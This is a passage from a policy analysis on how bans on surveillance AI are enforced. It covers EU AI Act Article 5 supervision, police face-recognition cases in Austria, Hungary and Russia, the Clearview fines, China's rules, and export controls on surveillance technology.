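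A similar protocol could forbid police to use face recognition to identify people at peaceful protests. In one respect it would be easier to negotiate than the treaty was, because American ratification is unlikely and drafters have less reason to weaken the text to get it. But it would be harder to agree on than the cloning ban, which took no tool away from police. European governments would have to give up a power that several of them want to keep, and they were the ones who insisted on the security exemption.

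## Enforcing bans inside countries

Neither the Council of Europe's treaty nor a protocol to it would provide inspectors or a court, so national authorities would have to enforce any ban, as they do for most of the EU's AI Act. This works tolerably well against a company with an office in the country, much less well against the police, and hardly at all where the police are not accountable to anyone.

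### From a complaint to a penalty

Suppose a call centre uses software that reads its workers' emotions, which Article 5 of the AI Act forbids. A worker complains to the authority named in the law. The authority demands the company's records, decides that the software is illegal, orders the company to stop and fines it. The company can then appeal to a court. Every step is harder when the offender is a police force that has illegally scanned the faces of people at a march.

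| Step | Against a company | Against a police force |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Usually has no stake in the outcome | The government that runs the police also appoints and pays the regulator |
| Complaint | Workers can see the software | People in the crowd may never learn that police scanned them |
| Evidence | The authority can demand documents and data | Police may plead secrecy, or may have kept no record |
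| Decision | Contradicts a business | May contradict a minister |
| Penalty | Comes out of profits | Moves public money from one budget to another |
| Appeal | A court can correct the regulator | Helps only if judges are independent and police obey them |

The AI Act requires police to notify two national authorities each time they use live face recognition, so a record should exist even if nobody in the crowd noticed the cameras. But the Act lets each country decide how much to fine its own public bodies, or whether to fine them at all.

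### Who supervises Article 5

The EU AI Act's bans began to apply in February 2025, but almost nobody could enforce them for the first eighteen months. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) explains that the enforcement rules took effect only on 2 August 2026. Before then, people could in principle go to a national court.

Three kinds of authority now enforce the EU's AI Act, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission's AI Office supervises AI systems whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model, as well as systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions. National authorities handle everything else. According to the Law Society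 of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*, they also supervise AI used by police, border agencies and courts, even where the AI Office would otherwise be responsible, so when a state is suspected of breaking the rules, its own authorities handle the case.

Governments had until 2 August 2025 to appoint these authorities. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the law, found the following on 17 June 2026, more than ten months after the deadline:

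- Nine countries had named both of the authorities the Act requires: Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia.
- Twelve, including France, Germany, Poland and Spain, had named one or were still passing the necessary law.
- Six had named neither: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece.

Appointing an authority to enforce a ban does not guarantee that it will be independent of the government. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* describes bodies that should be "independent, impartial and unbiased", with access to a developer's documents, data sets and source code. Hungary gave the job to its minister for enterprise development. A minister can investigate a software company but is unlikely to rule against the interior minister, a fellow cabinet member.

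The Commission can take a government to court for failing to appoint anyone. It also runs an online complaints tool, but the tool covers only companies that the AI Office supervises, so people cannot use it to complain about being scanned by the police. In Denmark and Ireland, people scanned by the police may have no claim under Article 5, because both countries' opt-outs from EU policing rules largely exempt their police from the ban on live identification.

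### How large a fine can be

The maximum for breaking Article 5 is €35 million or 7% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, sets out. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion:

- 7% × €2 billion = €140 million
- €140 million is more than €35 million, so the maximum is €140 million.

For large companies, the Act caps fines at €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover below €500 million still faces up to €35 million. For small companies the lower figure applies, so a firm with a turnover of €20 million risks at most €1.4 million. This protects start-ups from ruinous fines, but some of the worst uses of AI come from small firms, since a few programmers are enough to build an app that undresses people in photographs.

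Authorities can also require a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). These orders may hurt more than fines. A company that sells one product, for example, would probably fear a recall more. The maximum fine for EU institutions is much lower, at €1.5 million.

### Investigations so far

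No authority is publicly known to have fined anyone under Article 5 by early December 2026. There have been a few smaller steps.

Denmark's Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen) announced in September that it had finished its first inspections for banned AI practices, which covered telemarketing and other industries (*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). According to the agency's guidance, it shares the work with the administration of the courts and with the data protection authority, which handles the bans on predicting crime and on inferring traits such as religion from people's bodies.

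The most detailed case comes from Italy, where Myndoor, a start-up near Milan, sold a plug-in for the office chat programs Slack and Microsoft Teams that estimated workers' stress from their messages. Employers could see a weekly summary if at least ten workers had switched the plug-in on. In May 2026 Italy's data protection authority warned the company that giving employers such reports would probably break the law, according to PPC Land (2026). The authority cited Article 5's ban on reading emotions at work but acted under its older data protection powers. It imposed no fine because only one employer had received a report, and that employer could not have worked out who was stressed.

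The absence of fines has several ordinary explanations. The enforcement rules were four months old. Two-thirds of member states had not finished appointing authorities by the summer. The Italian case took eleven months to get from inspection to warning, and a fine is likely to take longer because a company will almost certainly contest it. The Commission's procedure for cases about AI systems was still a draft in November, when the Future of Life Institute asked for stronger protection for outsiders who supply information in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). Under that draft, the Commission has five years to impose a fine, and any of six investigative steps restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, 2026).

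Some companies may also have dropped banned products before anyone investigated. That would be the best result of a ban, but it is hard to detect. When the Commission asked member states in 2025 whether the list of bans needed changing, most said no and added that they had too little experience to judge.

### A protester identified in Vienna

Older data protection law has so far restrained police more than Article 5 has. In March 2023 Austrian police photographed a man at a climate protest in Vienna and compared his face with a database of more than 600,000. The match led to a criminal investigation, which the authorities dropped because he had done nothing wrong. He found out about the face recognition only when he asked to see his file.

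epicenter.works, a Vienna digital rights group, complained on his behalf. The data protection authority ruled that the police had acted unlawfully, according to epicenter.works' *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition*. The police had relied on a general power that legislators wrote for fingerprint records. The authority held that biometric searches need a clear law of their own with safeguards written into it, and that internal police rules were not enough. By the group's reading, every search since 2020 that relied on the same power was illegal too.

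Article 5 would not have helped him, because it bans only live identification and the police ran this search afterwards. Austria also had no authority to take complaints under the AI Act. He did have a right to see his file, an independent regulator and an organisation willing to argue the case. The decision still came more than three years after the protest, and Austrian law does not allow the regulator to fine a public body.

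### Hungary's ban on Pride marches

On 18 March 2025, Hungary's parliament voted by 136 to 27 to ban assemblies that break a 2021 law against showing homosexuality to minors. Organisers of a banned march risked up to a year in prison, and attendees risked a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about €500). Parliament also extended the police's power to use face recognition to every petty offence, including attending a banned march.

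Hungarian and European rights groups argued that this broke Article 5. Attending a march is far less serious than the 16 types of crime that justify live identification. The government could say that its identification was not live, because Hungarian police send still pictures to a state forensic institute, which later compares them with official photographs. The groups replied that the system could return names while people were still marching, which would make it live in practice. They also argued that, regardless of timing, EU data protection law lets police process biometric data only when strictly necessary, and a petty offence can hardly meet that test.

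The Commission said it was examining the law. Shortly before the Budapest march, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen asked Hungary to let the march go ahead, but by then the Commission had opened no legal case over the new rules. About twenty EU governments had also criticised the rules.

The police banned the march, but on 28 June more than 100,000 people marched after Budapest's mayor, Gergely Karácsony, declared it a city event. In July the police said they would not take action against people who had attended. In January 2026 prosecutors charged Karácsony and asked a court to fine him. The size of the crowd may have protected the marchers more than Article 5 did, since fining them all would have meant more than 100,000 cases. The organisers of a small march in a provincial town could not count on that protection.

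The legal basis for the ban has since weakened. In April 2026 Hungarian voters removed Viktor Orbán's government, and days later the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the 2021 law breached EU law. The Commission had begun that case in July 2021, so the government was able to keep the law for almost five years by waiting out the procedure. The judgment requires Hungary to change the law, on which the Pride ban rests, but does not by itself remove the wider police power to use face recognition for petty offences. It is unclear whether the new parliament has removed that power.

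### Glukhin v. Russia

Police tracked Nikolay Glukhin through the Moscow metro in 2019. He had no effective regulator to complain to, and Russian courts upheld his fine, so he took his case to the European Court of Human Rights.

He first had to prove that the police had used face recognition. The police file did not mention it, and the Russian government neither confirmed nor denied using it. Russian law did not require the police to record such searches or tell anyone about them. The judges accepted his account anyway, because the police had identified him from pictures on Telegram within days and offered no other explanation. He also said an officer had told him that the metro's cameras had recognised him.

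The court could hear the case because the events took place before Russia left the European Convention on Human Rights. In July 2023 it unanimously found violations of his rights to privacy and free expression. It called the use of face recognition against him "particularly intrusive" and held that live face recognition needs the highest level of justification. It also found that using the technology against a peaceful protester was incompatible with a democratic society governed by the rule of law. The court ordered Russia to pay him €9,800 in damages and €6,400 in costs.

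There is no sign that Russia has paid. Under a law of June 2022, Russia will not carry out Strasbourg judgments that became final after 15 March that year. Council of Europe governments still list the judgment as not yet carried out, but they have little left to threaten Russia with because they have already expelled it.

Meanwhile, the cameras stayed in use. Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 Russian court cases and reported in March 2023 that face recognition had helped police arrest hundreds of protesters. By then, police were also using it to detain people on their way to a protest. The judgment still has some value outside Russia because the court's reasoning applies to the 46 states that remain, including Hungary and Georgia.

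### The Clearview fines

Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs from the internet and sold police a tool for searching them by face. European data protection authorities ruled that it had collected Europeans' facial data illegally.

| Country | Decision | Fine | Known to have been collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million | Nothing |
| Britain | May 2022 | £7.5 million | Nothing; still in the courts |
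| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | Nothing |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million | Nothing |
| France, for ignoring the first decision | May 2023 | €5.2 million | Nothing |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million | Nothing |

Clearview's EU fines total €95.7 million. The company says that it has no office or customers in the EU and that EU law does not apply to it. It has no known assets there to seize, and American courts generally will not enforce foreign fines. Clearview also appealed its British fine, which a tribunal cancelled in 2023 because the company served only foreign police and security agencies. A higher tribunal overturned that ruling in October 2025 and sent the case back.

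Larger fines would not solve this, and fines under Article 5 might be smaller. The article bans building face databases from images on the internet, but Clearview is probably small enough to benefit from the lower limit on fines. Regulators and campaigners have therefore turned to individuals. The Dutch authority said it would investigate whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable, and in October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers. The risk of arrest when travelling to Austria gives executives a reason to care about Austrian law that the company lacks.

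Enforcement worked better against Clearview's users and in the country where it has assets. In 2021, Sweden's privacy regulator fined the country's police 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, because officers had used Clearview without permission. In the United States, where Clearview has assets, people sued under an Illinois law on biometric data. In March 2025 a judge approved a settlement giving them 23% of the company, a stake then worth about $52 million. This suggests that a treaty should ban using such databases as well as creating them, since a government can usually enforce a ban against users on its own territory.

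### China's rules on face recognition

China has detailed rules on face recognition, and they are stricter on companies than many democracies' laws. The Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Public Security issued them in March 2025, and they took effect on 1 June. A company must:

- have a specific purpose and a real need for the technology
- get people's voluntary and informed consent, if consent is its legal basis, and let them withdraw it
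- offer another way to prove identity if one would serve the same purpose
- assess the effect on people's privacy before it starts
- register with the authorities once it holds the faces of 100,000 people

Nobody may install face-recognition devices in hotel rooms, public toilets or changing rooms. In other public places, cameras must be necessary for public security and marked with signs. Serious violations of the underlying privacy law can cost a company up to 50 million yuan (about €6 million) or 5% of its turnover.

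The rules place almost no limits on the police, and the ministry that runs the police helped write them. Consent isn't necessary where other laws give an agency the power to act. If a state body breaks the privacy law, the law requires its superiors to order a correction and discipline the officials responsible. There is no fine and no outside regulator, so the ministry is in effect responsible for judging its own conduct.

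Chinese courts do protect people against companies. In 2019 a law professor, Guo Bing, sued a safari park in Hangzhou that required season-ticket holders to have their faces scanned to enter. He won 1,038 yuan and an order for the park to delete his data. In March 2021 the state broadcaster exposed shops that secretly scanned their customers' faces, and several of the companies apologised.

The evidence on the police is very different. After protests against Covid restrictions in November 2022, officers in Beijing contacted people who had attended. The *New York Times* reported that police had used protesters' faces and phone data to find them, including one man who had worn a balaclava and changed his jacket. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja and three other economists, found that local police bought more face-recognition technology after unrest in their area, and that later protests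 were smaller where police had bought more of it. This evidence predates the 2025 rules, but those rules would not have stopped either practice.

Diplomats should be careful with a Chinese offer to ban "abuse of face recognition", because China could sign it sincerely and enforce it against shops and landlords without changing how police monitor protesters.

### What courts, journalists and campaigners add

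Regulators rarely found these cases by themselves. Italy inspected Myndoor after press reports. A *New York Times* investigation in January 2020 made Clearview widely known, and privacy groups then filed complaints in five European countries. Authorities in all five ruled against the company, although Austria's did not fine it. The Vienna protester needed help from epicenter.works. A government that signs a ban but makes it impossible for such groups to work has removed most of the ban's enforcement, even if the law stays the same.

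Courts matter most when the state is the defendant, but even then their power is limited. Ed Bridges's victory over South Wales Police changed the rules for face recognition cameras but did not end their use, which may be the right result. In Moscow, the courts rejected the activist Alyona Popova's claims over face recognition.

Journalists and campaigners can have some effect even in an autocracy, usually by exposing corruption rather than criticising policy. In 2020 a volunteer for the Russian digital rights group Roskomsvoboda paid an online seller about 16,000 roubles for a record of her own movements, taken from Moscow's cameras. Investigators opened a case against police officers suspected of leaking the data. The leak had embarrassed the authorities, but they could punish the officers without questioning the surveillance itself. Two years later the government labelled Roskomsvoboda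 a "foreign agent".

A treaty could require police to log every face-recognition search and, once an investigation is over, to tell the people they identified. This modest safeguard would have helped in several of these cases. The Vienna protester could challenge the police because they had recorded the search and had to show him the record, whereas Glukhin had to persuade judges that a search had taken place at all. Autocratic governments might keep the logs secret or falsify them. But outsiders can more easily show that a log is missing than that a search was disproportionate, and in countries such as Hungary, where some judges and journalists could still act, the requirement could have given them evidence to use.

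## Restricting the sale of surveillance technology

A government can refuse to supply surveillance technology to another country's police even if it cannot inspect them. It can require export licences, blacklist particular buyers, ban imports from the companies that supply them and stop its own citizens from investing in those companies. The United States has used all these measures against Chinese surveillance firms since 2019, while other democracies have relied more on licensing rules and voluntary codes. These measures have pushed some Western sellers out of repressive countries, but police in Xinjiang still get cameras made by blacklisted companies.

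### Predictive policing in Xinjiang

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police system in Xinjiang, flagged people for using too much electricity. It combines camera footage, phone data, checkpoint records and officials' reports, and sends local officers lists of people to investigate. Human Rights Watch learned how it worked partly by reverse-engineering the officers' phone app.

In November 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published leaked Chinese documents that describe what happened to the people on the lists. In one week of June 2017 the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang. Officials sent 15,683 of them (64%) to camps that the government called training centres and put another 706 in criminal detention. China's embassy in London called the documents a fabrication.

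The documents are strong evidence that the lists led to mass detention, but they provide no evidence that the platform could predict crime. Much of the "prediction" seems to have consisted of simple rules, such as flagging Uyghurs who used a particular file-sharing app. A ban on selling China the most advanced AI would not have prevented this, because the platform mainly needed cameras, databases and large numbers of police officers.

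Free Tibet's *Decoding China's Digital Surveillance in Tibet* describes police using devices that extract data from phones at checkpoints in Tibet as well as Xinjiang.

### What the American blacklist restricts

On 9 October 2019 the US Commerce Department added 28 Chinese organizations to its Entity List, a blacklist of foreign buyers. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019), they were Xinjiang's regional police bureau, 18 local bureaus, a police college and eight companies. The companies included the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the face-recognition developers SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu.

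Anyone sending American goods, software or technology to a listed organisation needs a licence, even for an ordinary hard drive. Officials refuse applications by default, with a few exceptions such as equipment that protects against chemical weapons. The rule also covers re-exports, so a distributor in Singapore cannot buy the drives in California and resell them to a listed organisation without a licence. A committee of government departments can add an organisation to the list by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one.

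The listing does not stop Americans from buying Hikvision's cameras, and it does not stop a Japanese company from selling Hikvision lenses that contain no American technology. Washington used other measures to restrict purchases and investment:

- Congress barred federal agencies from buying Hikvision and Dahua cameras from August 2019.
- The US government barred Americans from investing in Hikvision's and SenseTime's shares in 2021.
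- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) stopped approving new Hikvision and Dahua models in November 2022.

In October 2026 the FCC also began to block devices because of the chips inside them. Smalley (2026) reported in *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei* that the first two were a video transmitter and a dashboard camera with chips from a Huawei subsidiary. Hikvision has since confirmed that it will stop supplying cameras to the American market, according to Security Today's *Hikvision to Withdraw from U.S. Security Camera Marketplace* (2026). However, the FCC acts on national security grounds, to protect Americans from spying rather than to help anyone in Xinjiang.

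A listed company can also buy through a subsidiary that is not on the list. In September 2025 the Commerce Department tried to prevent this with its Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by listed parties, "individually or in aggregate", according to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025). If Hikvision owned 30% of a firm and Dahua 25%, their combined 55% would bring the firm under the rule. The department suspended the rule after six weeks as part of a trade truce with China. It has extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

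### Europe's licensing rule

The EU controls exports of surveillance technology through its 2021 regulation on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, because the bans in its AI Act do not cover exports. The regulation lists some surveillance products, such as equipment for intercepting phone calls, that always need a licence to leave the EU. Under Article 5, an exporter of an unlisted cyber-surveillance product needs a licence if its national authority warns that the product may be intended for internal repression or serious human rights violations. An exporter that discovers such a risk through its own checks must tell the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence.

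The clause works much better for spyware than for cameras. It applies only to products "specially designed" for covert surveillance through information and telecommunication systems. Under the European Commission's 2024 guidelines, cameras filming people in public places fall outside this definition. Face-recognition software might fall inside it, but only if its maker designed it for covert use. A European company could therefore sell an autocratic government enough cameras to cover a city without triggering the clause.

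The regulation is still in force, and each member state applies it to its own exporters. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers of FinFisher, a Munich company, with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence. FinFisher's alleged customers may also face lawsuits. In July 2026 Britain's Supreme Court ruled that Bahrain could not claim immunity from a lawsuit by two dissidents, according to Computer Weekly's *Bahrain cannot claim sovereign immunity for spyware attack against UK dissidents* (2026). The dissidents say Bahrain infected their computers with FinFisher's software in London in 2011. It took fifteen years from the alleged infection to establish that their case could proceed.

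### Voluntary codes

In December 2021 the United States, Australia, Denmark and Norway announced the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative. The United States and 24 other governments supported the code of conduct that followed in March 2023, promising to consider human rights when they license surveillance exports and to share information about risks. The code is not binding, and there has been little public sign of work under it since President Trump returned to office.

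The Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France launched in London in February 2024, is more active. It deals with commercial hacking tools, including spyware such as Pegasus that gives its operator access to a phone's messages and microphone. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) traced links between 435 entities in the market, across 42 countries. In October 2026 Apple warned people in 99 countries that such spyware had targeted them (Starks, 2026, *Apple notifications alert victims in 99 countries about mercenary spyware infections*).

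*The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (April 2025) is "voluntary and non-binding", and 27 countries have joined it. One is Hungary, which signed under Viktor Orbán after a senior member of his party had admitted that the government bought the spyware Pegasus. Israel, where Pegasus comes from, has not joined.

Guidelines for companies followed on 11 November 2026. According to *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* (Martin, 2026), they ask sellers to vet customers, build in safeguards, and stop sales and support when serious misuse is a credible risk. Of the 43 countries at the conference, 14 endorsed the guidelines, including the United States. There are no penalties for breaking them. The digital rights group Access Now had wanted a mandatory "kill switch" that would let a seller disable its product. In *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber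 tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026), Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center said there is no clear way to track what countries do to carry out either text.

Some gaps would remain even if everyone complied. *Mythical Beasts* (Roberts, 2026) points to brokers and resellers, who can hide both the seller and the buyer. According to a critique in Lawfare, governments may not be able to shape the open market without pushing part of it underground.

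The American position has become inconsistent, and the Trump administration seems to prefer promises to binding restrictions. It joined both Pall Mall texts, but in 2025 it also revived the US immigration enforcement agency's contract with the spyware company Paragon and lifted sanctions on three people linked to Intellexa, the group behind the Predator spyware.

| Measure | Legal force | State in early December 2026 |
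|---|---|---|
| US Entity List | Binding | In use; extension to subsidiaries suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| FCC equipment rules | Binding | Tightened in October 2026 |
| EU dual-use regulation | Binding | In force; ordinary cameras not covered |
| Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative | Voluntary | Little visible activity |
| Pall Mall Process | Voluntary | 27 countries in the code for states; 14 behind the guidelines for companies |

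### Whether face recognition reduces protest in China

The economics paper *AI-tocracy* linked police purchases of face recognition in China to smaller protests. It combined almost three million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 with 9,267 incidents of unrest found in news reports from 2014 to 2020.

The technology's effect on protest is hard to measure because police buy most of it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make the cameras look as if they caused protests. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects how much people protest but which the police cannot control. In areas that had already bought a lot of face recognition, weather that usually favours protest led to less unrest than it did elsewhere.

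This is fairly good evidence that something in the heavily equipped areas discouraged protest, but it does not prove that the software was the cause. Those areas may also have hired more officers or recruited more informers. The study adjusted for some differences between areas, such as wealth, but could not adjust for all of them. News reports are also an imperfect measure of protest, since a local government that is good at preventing protests may also be good at preventing coverage of them.

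The study also found that companies produced about 49% more software in the two years after they won a government contract. Police contracts gave them access to large amounts of data, such as street-camera video, for training their systems. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) adds that companies became more likely to export after winning police contracts.

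### Who buys surveillance AI, and when

The export study covers 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021, which the researchers found in company announcements and news reports and then checked by hand. China sold the most, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. The table shows the average number of deals per buying country among the world's 100 largest economies. The third row shows what remains after subtracting the Chinese and American deals.

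| Seller | Mature democracies | Autocracies and weak democracies |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| All other countries | 14.2 | 5.5 |
| Total | 18.2 | 8.5 |

Autocracies and weak democracies bought about a quarter of their surveillance systems from China and nearly two-thirds from countries other than China and the United States. Germany was the second-largest seller of "smart city" systems, after China. American controls on Chinese firms therefore affect only part of the trade.

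Beraja and colleagues compared China's surveillance deals with its exports of other advanced technology, such as robotics, to find out whether China favours autocratic buyers. The comparison removes the effect of China trading more with some countries than others. On that measure, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 42 points. American exports showed no such pattern.

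Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in years of domestic unrest. Their purchases had not been rising before the unrest, they did not buy more of other advanced technology in those years, and mature democracies showed no similar pattern. This suggests that unrest caused the purchases.

The study cannot show how buyers used the technology, so it counts a deal to monitor a bridge the same as a deal to monitor an opposition office. The quality of elections tended to decline in countries that bought Chinese systems during unrest, but the cameras may not have caused the decline, because a government that is cracking down may take other measures at the same time. The data also omit secret sales and end in 2021, too early to say much about the American blacklist.

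### Effects on companies and police

Hikvision's revenue rose 60%, from 57.7 billion yuan in 2019 to 92.5 billion in 2024, while its profit fell slightly, from 12.4 billion to 12.0 billion. SenseTime grew much less and now earns most of its money from generative AI. Spending cuts by Chinese local governments probably hurt SenseTime's surveillance business at least as much as the US blacklist did.

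The listings made some partners more cautious. Within days, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began to review a joint project with SenseTime, according to WorldECR (2019). Hikvision may have felt pressure too. In December 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had ended contracts held by five Xinjiang subsidiaries that the United States had blacklisted separately the year before.

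Police in Xinjiang could still get cameras despite restrictions on sales. *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi 2026), a study by the Washington research group C4ADS, used government purchasing records from Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. Police bureaus were the main buyers, and Hikvision was still a major manufacturer of the equipment. Most projects went through Chinese distributors, especially the three big telecommunications companies, so a police force can get Hikvision cameras without buying from Hikvision directly. Kondi concludes that controls on named manufacturers become less effective as China's own industry grows, and recommends also targeting distributors and end users.

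China still depends on foreign technology in some places. Xinjiang's data centres still require compatibility with American technology, according to C4ADS's *Hardwired Repression* (2026). Campaign for Uyghurs (2026) complains that export controls miss cloud computing and digital services, which a customer can use without importing anything. The American chip rule of 16 November 2026 covers some remote access to computing power, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). But the rule is about advanced computing, and a police database can run on much less.

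Blacklisting works better against companies that need Western customers or suppliers. In February 2024 the United States blacklisted Sandvine, a Canadian company whose equipment had helped Egypt's government block websites and monitor the internet. Sandvine changed its leadership and said it would leave 56 countries, and the Commerce Department removed it from the list that October. The department had blacklisted NSO Group, the Israeli maker of Pegasus spyware, in November 2021. Israel then reportedly cut the number of countries where its companies could sell cyber tools from 102 to 37.

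A government that loses one supplier may find another. Amnesty International reported in September 2025 that Pakistan had used Sandvine's technology to filter the internet and replaced it in 2023 with a system from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company. Leaked documents showed that Geedge had also supplied Myanmar. But Pakistan's new system still used components from American and French companies, and a German company's technology helped Pakistan intercept phone calls. If all these countries had refused to allow these sales, the system would at least have cost more and taken longer to build.

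Western companies also helped build China's surveillance system. In September 2025 the Associated Press reported that American firms had sold billions of dollars' worth of technology to Chinese police and government agencies over many years. IBM had worked with a Chinese defence contractor on a national policing system in 2009, and one of its former Chinese partners later developed software for the Xinjiang platform. IBM said it was not responsible for any misuse of old systems. By the time the US government blacklisted the Xinjiang police in 2019, Chinese companies could supply most of what they needed, so export controls would probably have achieved more ten years earlier.

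### Controls as a bargaining chip

Chinese leaders describe American controls as part of a campaign to hold their country back. In March 2023 Xi Jinping accused Western countries led by the United States of "containment, encirclement and suppression". The accusation is partly plausible, because the United States uses the same blacklist against police abuses and military rivals. But it also listed Sandvine, a Canadian company, and NSO, an Israeli one, and containing China doesn't explain those listings.

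Supporters of controls reply that governments ignore criticism that has no consequences. They can point to Sandvine, which changed its behaviour within months. They have no example of a Chinese police force changing in a comparable way, but talks that never mention surveillance have not produced one either.

There is little evidence that the Xinjiang blacklist has prevented talks on AI safety. It was in place when Biden and Xi agreed to start them and when Trump and Xi announced an incident channel. Sanctions on individuals have disrupted diplomacy more. In June 2023 China refused a meeting between the US defence secretary and its own defence minister, Li Shangfu, who was under US sanctions for buying Russian weapons. In March 2021 the EU sanctioned four Chinese officials over Xinjiang, and China retaliated against members of the European Parliament, which then froze an investment agreement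 with China. Governments that want to keep talking should probably avoid sanctioning the officials they need to meet.

Export controls can help talks by giving a government something to trade, but human rights may suffer when it does. In 2020 the United States blacklisted a Chinese police forensics institute over abuses in Xinjiang. It removed the institute from the blacklist in November 2023, the week Biden met Xi, to secure China's cooperation against fentanyl. Fentanyl kills tens of thousands of Americans a year, so the deal was defensible, but it did not require China to change anything in Xinjiang.

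The United States also suspended the Affiliates Rule, and in return China suspended its controls on rare earths, minerals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). When Washington extended its suspension in November 2026, China extended the suspension of its export controls on 16 American entities by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The rule would have made the Xinjiang listings harder to evade, but it also covered subsidiaries of companies listed for other reasons, which made it a much bigger threat to Chinese industry and more valuable in negotiations.

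Both suspensions run out around 10 January 2027, less than a month after Trump and Xi are due to meet in Miami. A separate rule for subsidiaries of companies listed over human rights abuses would be less useful in a trade negotiation and so easier to keep. Washington could also publish what each company must do to get off the list. Sandvine could get off by changing its conduct, but Washington removed the Chinese institute because it wanted help with something else.
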